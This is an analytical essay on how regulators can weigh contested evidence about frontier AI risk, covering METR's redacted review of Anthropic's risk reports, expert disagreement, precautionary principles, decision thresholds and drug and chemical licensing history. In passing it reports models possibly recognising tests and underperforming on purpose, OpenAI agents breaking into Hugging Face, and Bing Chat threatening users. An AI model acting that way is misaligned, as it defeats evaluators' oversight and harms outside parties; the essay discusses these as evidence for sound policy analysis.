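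The cause of the speed-up is also hard to determine. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this very little weight. An earlier METR trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), gave it reason to be wary of such answers. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

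Even an accurate answer about how fast one person works wouldn't show how fast the company is progressing. If a researcher spends half her time on coding and half on work that AI cannot do, instant coding would only double her output. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to model how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

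Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

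The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But because the threshold was two, "less than two" told readers that Anthropic had not reached it, when "about two" would have meant that it might have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

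### Who controls the evidence?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a serious argument, although the same secrecy protects Anthropic from its competitors. To its credit, the company let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted its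 own August statement.

Key evidence had been private before. When an earlier Mythos model showed a sudden jump in ability, Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers rather than AI. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly". METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to show much.

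Outside reviewers depend on the developer's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. If companies can veto reviews, though, the published ones may be a favourable selection, even if each is honest. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Officials could then check the reasoning without making the report public, but this might not settle the disagreement, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

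### How tests mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw the capability out, a process researchers call elicitation. In the biology trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, and some barely used the models at all. Hong and colleagues suspect that more skilled users would have got more out of them. Their data only weakly support this, because participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Still, eight weeks of novices' attempts are weak evidence of what a trained team could extract.

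A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Mythos 5.2 may have done in its sandbox. It could hide an ability by underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Testers can look for signs of this. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. But the reasoning check works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour, and the checklist relies on the developer answering honestly.

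The age of the results is another source of disagreement. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. Tests also become less informative as models improve. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that models have saturated the company's best tests of AI research tasks, which means they score so close to the top that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. It also mentions a gap in Anthropic's safety classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, so evidence about safeguards can be out of date too.

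Rare catastrophes are harder still to assess because there is no record from which to calculate their frequency. To rule out a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack with 95% confidence from experience alone, an official would need about 3,000 years without one. Those years would also have to resemble the next one, but each new model changes the odds. People therefore rely on threat models and expert forecasts, and the forecasts can be badly wrong. Before the biology trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the central tasks, and the second figure was about five times too high.

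### How often do experts agree?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The study measured agreement by how often different researchers' scores favoured the same proposal out of two, so random choices would produce 50%.

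Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix.

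The researchers were judging the quality of proposed research, not the danger of a model, and they may agree more often about danger. Many proposals answered the same question and may have been about equally good, which would make disagreement unsurprising. The method also used scores from different people for the two proposals in a pair, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

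The 53% is more relevant to a regulator than the 77%. Baig and colleagues reached the higher figure partly by setting aside the close calls, which suits a benchmark, but a regulator has to decide those too. The study gives a reason to distrust a single expert's judgement and some support for letting experts argue before they vote, although the rise from 53% to 68% also reflects leaving out the less confident judgements.

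### What can a regulator infer?

- A model succeeds at a dangerous task: It has the capability, at least under the test's conditions. Whether an attacker could reach it through the safeguards, or turn it into real harm, needs separate evidence.
- A model fails: These testers, with this much effort, did not get the capability out. The result carries more weight if specialists had plenty of time and a version without safeguards, and if someone checked that the model was not holding back.
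- A human trial finds no significant difference: The trial limits how large the effect can be for those people and those models. Take an official who began with even odds between "no effect" and "models double a novice's odds of success". By a rough calculation from the completion counts in the biology trial, she should still give the doubling about a 30% chance. If she considers a doubling harmful, and a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, that is above the 10% at which she should refuse.
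- A developer treats its model as over a threshold: The company has chosen to be careful, and officials can reasonably hold it to the matching safeguards. They cannot infer that anyone has measured the danger. A statement that a model is under a threshold deserves more scrutiny, because the company gains from it.
- An outside reviewer reports a conclusion but not the evidence: People with access found the case persuasive, which is worth more than the developer's word alone. Nobody else can tell whether they overlooked another explanation. A regulator with legal power to see the unredacted version should read it before relying on the conclusion.
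- Experts disagree: The regulator should first find out whether they read the same material and answered the same question. If they did, the split is a sign of real uncertainty, and an official who picks the more eminent side only hides it.

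## Should a regulator wait for proof of harm?

When experts disagree, a regulator still has to choose whether to act now or wait for better evidence. Waiting amounts to approval if systems can be deployed by default, and to refusal if they need permission first. Regulators of chemicals, food and pollution faced this choice long before AI, and much of their argument has been about the precautionary principle.

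### Weak and strong precaution

A forerunner of the precautionary principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, guided German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. By 2003, versions of the precautionary principle had appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The versions differ so much in strength that two people who both endorse the principle may agree on very little.

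The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak version of the precautionary principle: where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one reason for inaction. An official could follow the declaration and still approve every model she saw if she thought none of the available precautions were cost-effective. Sunstein accepts the reasoning behind this version, which he compares to insurance, and agrees that even a low risk may justify regulation.

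The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, states a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) is stricter. It says an activity should not proceed if its potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, so applying the Charter's wording to AI would stop every frontier model.

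Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. The Fable 5 suspension is an example. Leaving the model on the market might have helped attackers. Suspending it took a tool away from people who repair software, which may have let an attacker find a flaw before they did. Nobody had shown that either course was safe, so a rule requiring proof of safety would have prohibited both.

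He thinks strong versions seem to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. Vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. People also focus on a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is, and neglect the side effects of the regulation itself.

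In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) defends the principle as a rule that firms must prove their products safe, which requires them to research the risks. Drug regulation suggests he is right that such a rule need not prevent action. The FDA puts the burden of proof on the company and still approves drugs, though delays harm patients who would have benefited from earlier access.

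Assigning the burden of proof also does not settle how much proof is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as an open question how plausible a threat must be before it warrants precaution.

### A narrower rule for catastrophes

Sunstein, in *Averting Catastrophe*, later defended a more limited form of precaution for cases where officials lack important information and the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Officials may then need the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If releasing a model might kill millions of people and blocking it would at worst cost billions of dollars, an official following this rule would block it.

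The rule is meant for Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein notes that some people see the risk of an AI catastrophe this way.

Maximin treats a one-in-ten chance of disaster the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, so it makes sense only for an official who cannot tell which she faces. Most officials will know a little more than that. It also works only when just one of the options could lead to catastrophe. If refusing to approve a model could leave a power grid open to attack by someone else's model, both options have a disastrous worst case, and Sunstein's complaint about strong precaution applies to maximin as well.

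### Evidence-based policy and its critics

The same argument arose over AI in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers published an essay arguing that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. A larger group, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), then developed the position in *Science*. Their paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argues that policy should be informed by evidence and should also produce more of it. They regard expert disagreement as a reason to speed up research. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that policymakers should help scientists work towards consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

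That is good advice for the long run, but it is no guide for an official who must decide within days while the experts still disagree.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticised the 2024 essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five months before the *Science* paper came out. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Subtle harms are also harder to measure than blatant ones, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

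Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action, including on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 essay did not disclose five of its authors' company ties. The essay later added a general notice that some authors had unlisted affiliations. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but those who benefit can still be right about the evidence.

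Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they say it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers.

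Companies might object that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

A deployment gate has both procedural and substantive parts. A duty to test a model and report the results is procedural, while a refusal to allow deployment is substantive. But a duty to test can also act as a temporary ban if the developer must wait for the results, as OpenAI found during its two weeks of restricted release.

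Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* article, and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of gates. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, under human control. They doubt that experts will ever agree on the catastrophic risks, because the two camps have different worldviews that data are unlikely to reconcile. They therefore prefer what they call resilience, meaning policies that are useful whichever camp is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and better tools for defenders. They reject licensing for powerful models because they think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies.

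They also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban that rests on one camp's forecast. It has less force against a short delay for a test, especially since people outside the dispute could suffer harm, such as a cyberattack, and their freedom from that harm matters too.

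The essay's case depends partly on how organisations deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in low-stakes uses before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is some evidence against this, since capable agents had enough access to do damage outside OpenAI. But the break-in was also the kind of limited shock that a resilient society is supposed to absorb and learn from.

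Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities improve quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Officials may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. There is solid evidence on fake media and software vulnerabilities, but the dilemma is worse for several future risks because the case for them still depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report deliberately does not recommend any policy.

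All of these writers want governments to collect more evidence, but they disagree about whether an official may refuse a release before having it. The answer depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be to block a safe system or release a dangerous one.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

The earlier rule for weighing wrongful approval against wrongful refusal also works with benefits and losses. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model if it is safe, L the loss from releasing it if it is harmful, and p, as before, the probability of harm. Compared with refusing, approving has an expected value of:

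(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when p is less than B / (B + L), and the official should then approve. B and L should both count only what the model adds to existing tools.

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $30 billion if safe and losses of $2,000 billion if harmful. The threshold for refusing it is 30 / 2,030, or about 1.48%. The official should refuse if she thinks the chance of harm is higher than that, even if the model is very probably safe, so waiting for proof would be a serious mistake.

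If the worst plausible loss were only $10 billion, the threshold would be 30 / 40, or 75%, and the official should allow deployment unless she had strong evidence of harm. People who demand evidence before restricting AI are right about harms of this size, but precaution is justified for much larger ones if their probability is not negligible.

### Three experts, two answers

Suppose the official asks three experts for the probability of harm, and they say 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, so this spread is realistic. The 1.48% threshold falls between 1% and 10%.

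The simplest way to combine them is to average them, which gives (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7%, well above the threshold. Approving would have an expected value of about minus $45 billion, so the official refuses.

Another method averages the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. The official multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, which gives the geometric mean:

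(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.111111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

Converting back into a probability gives about 1.03%, which is below the threshold, and approving is now worth about $9 billion. Changing the method of averaging has reversed the decision, even though the experts and the stakes are the same as before.

The ordinary average depends mostly on the most worried expert. If the optimist said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average would barely move, but if the pessimist said 20% instead of 10%, it would rise to about 7%. The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal ratios, so an estimate ten times lower roughly cancels one ten times higher. Lowering the optimist's estimate to 0.01% would reduce the geometric mean from 1.03% to about 0.48%. If any expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said.

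The ordinary average is the better choice if the experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, and the official has no idea which. She then faces a one-in-three chance that the risk is really 10%, and should take that chance seriously. The geometric mean is more attractive if each expert has made a noisy estimate of the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some multiple. It is also convenient because, when new evidence arrives and everyone agrees how strong it is, the official gets the same answer whether she updates each expert's estimate before combining them or updates the combined estimate. With the ordinary average, the order can change the answer slightly.

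The regulator will seldom know which description fits. She should choose the method before she hears the estimates, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the answer they want. She could also give more weight to forecasters with good records, though few people have a record on catastrophes. If the decision changes with the method, the existing evidence is not enough to settle it, and she should consider what another test would add.

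### What is another test worth?

Suppose a test catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. At the 3.7% estimate, 370 of 10,000 models like this one would be harmful and 9,630 would be safe. The test would pass 74 of the harmful models and 8,667 of the safe ones. A model that passes would therefore have a 0.85% chance of being harmful (74 / 8,741), which is below the threshold. A model that fails would have a chance of about 23.5%.

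The official can now approve the models that pass and refuse the others. Her expected gain is $11.2 billion for each model, compared with zero if she refuses without testing, so the test is worth $11.2 billion for each model before the cost of delay.

At 1.03% she would have approved even without the test. The test still helps because it removes 80% of the expected losses, or about $16.5 billion, while giving up 10% of the expected benefits, or about $3 billion. The net gain is about $13.5 billion.

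| Estimated chance of harm | Decision without the test | Chance of harm after a pass | Chance of harm after a fail | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (optimist) | Approve | 0.02% | 0.8% | Nothing |
| 1% (middle expert) | Approve | 0.2% | 7.5% | $13.0bn |
| 1.03% (geometric mean of odds) | Approve | 0.2% | 7.7% | $13.5bn |
| 3.7% (ordinary average) | Refuse | 0.85% | 23.5% | $11.2bn |
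| 10% (pessimist) | Refuse | 2.4% | 47% | Nothing |

With the test, the choice of averaging method no longer affects the decision, because both methods lead to approval after a pass and refusal after a fail. But the optimist would approve a model even if it failed, and the pessimist would refuse one even if it passed. The test can change the decision only for someone whose estimate lies between about 0.19% and 6.3%.

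This may be why some safety tests fail to end arguments. A more accurate test could persuade both the pessimist and the optimist. The pessimist would accept a pass if the test caught at least 88% of harmful models instead of 80%, and the optimist would accept a fail if it wrongly failed only 5% of safe models instead of 10%. An official could ask each side in advance what result would change its mind, then commission the test that comes closest to meeting those requirements.

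People may also disagree about how good the test is. It might catch only half of harmful models if some recognise the test and behave well. For the official who starts with a 3.7% chance of harm, a pass would then lower that chance only to about 2.1%, which is still above the threshold. The test has to catch at least 65% of harmful models to be of any use to that official.

### When does waiting pay?

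Waiting is worthwhile if it will bring evidence that could change the decision, and if that evidence arrives before the benefits lost to delay exceed its value. Suppose the $30 billion of benefits arrives evenly over one year, until a newer model takes over, and a later release would not reduce the possible loss. An official who starts at 3.7% should be willing to wait up to about five months for the test, and one who starts at 1.03% up to about six. If a shorter period of use also reduced the possible loss, both should be willing to wait longer.

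The biology trial with novices took too long, from start to publication, to have met that deadline. Waiting a week for targeted testing on a disputed jailbreak is much easier to justify. If nobody is running a test, waiting has drawbacks and produces no evidence.

The calculation also changes if a mistake can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one whose weights it has published, and Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards on published models are easier to remove. Suppose that monitoring and withdrawal would prevent three-quarters of the loss from the hypothetical model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, L falls to $500 billion and the threshold rises to 30 / 530, or about 5.7%. An official who believes the 3.7% estimate should approve the model as an online service but not allow the developer to publish its weights.

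She would also learn from the online release, since real use might reveal a problem that every test had missed. This is part of the case for staged release, because finding the same problem after the weights are out would be too late to affect the decision to release them.

Refusing a model is usually easier to reverse than approving it, because the official can still approve it next month. But some losses during the delay may be permanent, such as the records a hospital loses in an attack on a flaw that the model could have helped repair. Refusing one developer's model also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one a few weeks later. In that case, the official should count only the losses that her refusal would prevent.

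### A calculation for drug trials

Economists have made this kind of calculation with real data on drugs. In a trial, a useless drug may look effective by luck (a Type I error), or an effective drug may look useless (a Type II error). Trial designers conventionally limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, whether the disease is mild or fatal.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what limit on the chance of approving a useless drug would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional limit is too lenient. The chance of approving a useless drug is different from p, the probability that a particular product is harmful, but the trade-off between the two errors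 is the same.

An earlier version of the work, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the steps:

1. Score the severity of each disease by adding its deaths to the years that patients live with disability, and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. Score the side effects of medical treatment in the same way. The result was 0.07, and they used it for every drug.
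3. Assume that the drug is equally likely to work or not to work.
4. Find the size of trial and the limit on error that give the lowest expected harm, counting patients in the trial and those who wait for its result.

For pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so it is worth accepting a higher chance of approving useless drugs. The best trial is also smaller than for prostate cancer, with about 1,000 patients in each group instead of 2,400, because patients die while a large trial runs. In the 2015 figures, the conventional limit on the chance of approving a useless drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five.

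Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would justify the usual limit. For a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, it would be a mild disease with about 17,500 patients nationwide. None of the 25 diseases they studied resembles that. They trace the convention to quality control in factories, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

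The assumptions are simplified. In reality, side effects differ from drug to drug, earlier trials usually give some idea of whether a drug works, and the benefit of a drug that works may be small rather than one fixed amount. A regulator could replace each assumption with better data as they became available. It would probably still be true that a fatal disease without a treatment justifies a looser limit.

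The FDA has not adopted the method. It has issued guidance on using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's results, to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. But as a disappointed commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out, the first design approach the guidance proposes is still to calibrate the trial to the Type I error rate. A regulator can therefore modernise its statistics without changing how it balances the two errors.

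### Where the arithmetic fails

Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up deaths and disabilities in a national study, but an AI regulator has no comparable data for a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as a car insurer has, or an exact model, as a poker player has. Since neither exists for AI risk, they regard the estimates as personal judgements and the cost-benefit calculations as unworkable. They add that restricting AI might make a catastrophe more likely, so even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain, as well as its size.

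They are right that no data could separate a 1% risk from a 3% risk in the example, although the decision depends on the difference. But an official who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide. If she approves the model, she is acting as though the risk were below 1.48%, or as though B and L differed from the values she stated.

The formula is more useful if she calculates the threshold first and then asks whether the experts' estimates are clearly on one side of it. If the estimates all fell between 5% and 20%, she could refuse without settling which was right. If they fall on both sides of the threshold, she should say so in her reasons rather than hide the disagreement by averaging them.

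Unlimited losses cause a different problem. As L grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and with a loss of $100 trillion it would be 0.03%. Some people think human extinction would be incomparably worse than that, because it would also prevent all future lives. If L is infinite, any chance of extinction above zero outweighs any benefit. But refusing the model probably carries some tiny chance of extinction too, for example if it would have helped to stop a pandemic. Approving and refusing then both have an infinite expected loss, and the official has no way to choose between them. This is Sunstein's objection to strong precaution in mathematical form. She can avoid the problem by giving the loss a very large but finite value, but that value then largely decides the case.

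The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge this problem with drugs, where small benefits to many patients may come with devastating harm to a few. But a patient in a drug trial at least has a chance of being cured, while many victims of an AI-assisted attack would have had no stake in the release and no say in it.

An official could require developers to pay for the damage, although no company could pay $2,000 billion. She could also give extra weight to losses that fall on bystanders, although no expert on AI can tell her what the right weight is. If all the losses in the example fell on bystanders and she counted them double, the threshold would drop from 1.48% to 0.74%. She would then refuse the model even on the lower of the two combined estimates, 1.03%.

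## Who has to prove what in older licensing regimes, and does the model suit AI?

After deciding how much risk to accept, a regulator still needs rules on who must supply the evidence and what happens to the product in the meantime. The US Congress has written such rules for drugs, chemicals, nuclear plants and aircraft, and has rewritten several after something went wrong.

| US regime | Who must prove what | Standard of proof | If the authority doesn't decide in time |
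|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938–1962 | Company: the drug is safe | Adequate tests and enough information to judge | Drug goes on sale |
| New drugs, since 1962 | Company: the drug is safe and effective | For effectiveness, "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies | Drug stays off the market |
| New chemicals, 1976–2016 | Agency: the chemical may be harmful | A possible "unreasonable risk" | Production can start |
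| New chemicals, since 2016 | Agency must make a finding either way | "Not likely" to present an unreasonable risk | Production waits |
| Existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | Agency: the chemical is harmful and no milder rule would do | Substantial evidence in the agency's record | Chemical stays on sale |
| Nuclear plants | Applicant: the plant is safe enough | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection | Plant can't run |
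| Aircraft | Manufacturer: the design meets the safety rules | Compliance with each rule | Aircraft can't enter service |

### Drugs and the sixty-day clock

Under the 1938 drug law, a company's application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the FDA acted, though officials could extend the period to 180 days. In a memoir published by the FDA, medical officer Frances Kelsey recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day. She understood that a drug had once reached the market because someone missed the deadline.

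Kelsey joined the agency in August 1960. About a month later her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The applicant, Merrell, had sent about thirty doctors' reports, and Kelsey thought many were closer to testimonials than to studies. A chemist found mistakes in the translations from German. A pharmacologist pointed out that the drug might have seemed safe in animals only because they absorbed very little of it.

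Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which kept the drug off the market. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more gaps. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could harm an adult, nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only its use late in pregnancy. The company's representative pressed her to finish the review before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. That November, the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after reports of birth defects.

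Under the 1938 US drug law, officials could refuse a drug if tests did not show it to be safe or if they had too little information to tell. The burden of proof was therefore on Merrell, the company applying to sell thalidomide. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* mistakenly says that Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, would have had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it. The law's weak point was its default, which let a drug go on sale if officials did not object in time. Kelsey admitted that her objections were largely theoretical and that she had not foreseen missing limbs. If she had needed proof of harm, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale.

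The law also had a large loophole. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and had told many of them not to bother much with records. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 births of deformed infants in the United States that were tied to the drug, although according to Kelsey, the mother had got it abroad in about half of these cases. A gate for AI would have the same loophole if a developer could give an unapproved model to thousands of people by calling them testers.

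The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. The company also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect.

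The word "could" matters when experts disagree, because it lets a company with good trials succeed even if some specialists remain unpersuaded. Support from every specialist would not save a drug with bad trials. Congress fixed the kind of evidence in advance and left the agency to judge whether a particular study qualified. The same law let the health secretary suspend an approved drug at once for an "imminent hazard". The secretary had to make that decision personally and offer the company a fast hearing, whereas Anthropic got no such hearing in June 2026.

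### What caution and haste cost

The stricter rule also did harm. The free-market site Econlib cites the pharmacologist William Wardell, who estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because nitrazepam, a relatively safe sedative, reached the United States five years after Britain. Caution about another sleeping pill had spared many children, but this delay may have killed adults who took something more dangerous instead. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the requirement to prove effectiveness cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Both figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without the delay, as must any estimate of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

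Congress tried to speed up drug reviews in 1992 by letting the FDA collect fees from companies and tying that money to review deadlines. Missing a deadline threatened the agency's budget but did not put the drug on the market. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that urgent drugs with a six-month deadline were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. It also found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, and almost seven times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

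Drugs whose reviews run up to the deadline may simply be harder cases, and FDA officials disputed an earlier study along the same lines. Still, a 30-day review of an AI model could rush reviewers in the same way. Reviewers facing any deadline for AI should be able to request a specific missing test, so that a real doubt doesn't force them to choose between approving the model and losing funding.

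### Chemicals and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the government. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to run a standard set of safety tests first. If the agency did nothing, production could start. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market unless the EPA could show an unreasonable risk. To order tests on one of these chemicals, the agency generally needed some evidence of risk or of widespread exposure, and that evidence was often what the tests would have provided.

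The EPA had a strong case against asbestos. It spent ten years on the issue, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the law required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, without properly assessing measures in between, such as warning labels and workplace controls.

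The court also wanted more evidence on the safety of substitutes, because cars with asbestos-free brakes might crash more often. It objected to the cost of some parts of the ban as well. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years for $128–227 million, or at least $43 million per life.

The EPA lost even though the evidence on cancer was strong. If an AI law required officials to prove that a refusal was the least burdensome option, they would have to show in a few weeks why better classifiers, vetted users or a staged release would not be enough. It is reasonable to require that proof before a permanent ban, but requiring it before a short pause would mean that no pause ever happened. The court was right about substitutes, though, because people who can't use one model will use another, which may have weaker safeguards.

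In 2016, Congress dropped the least-burdensome rule and told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical is dangerous, although the agency still considers cost when deciding what to do about it. For new chemicals, the agency must now make an affirmative finding before production starts. If it misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. Manufacturers complain that the queue delays safer substitutes for older chemicals. The EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in commercial use in 2024, 35 years after its first attempt.

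### Nuclear plants and rare disasters

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if the applicant shows "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public. This standard allows some risk, and the commission has declined to define it as a fixed probability. In practice, an applicant shows that the plant meets detailed technical rules and would survive a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, with backup systems and a safety margin. A federal court held in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but it may weigh the cost of safety measures beyond that level.

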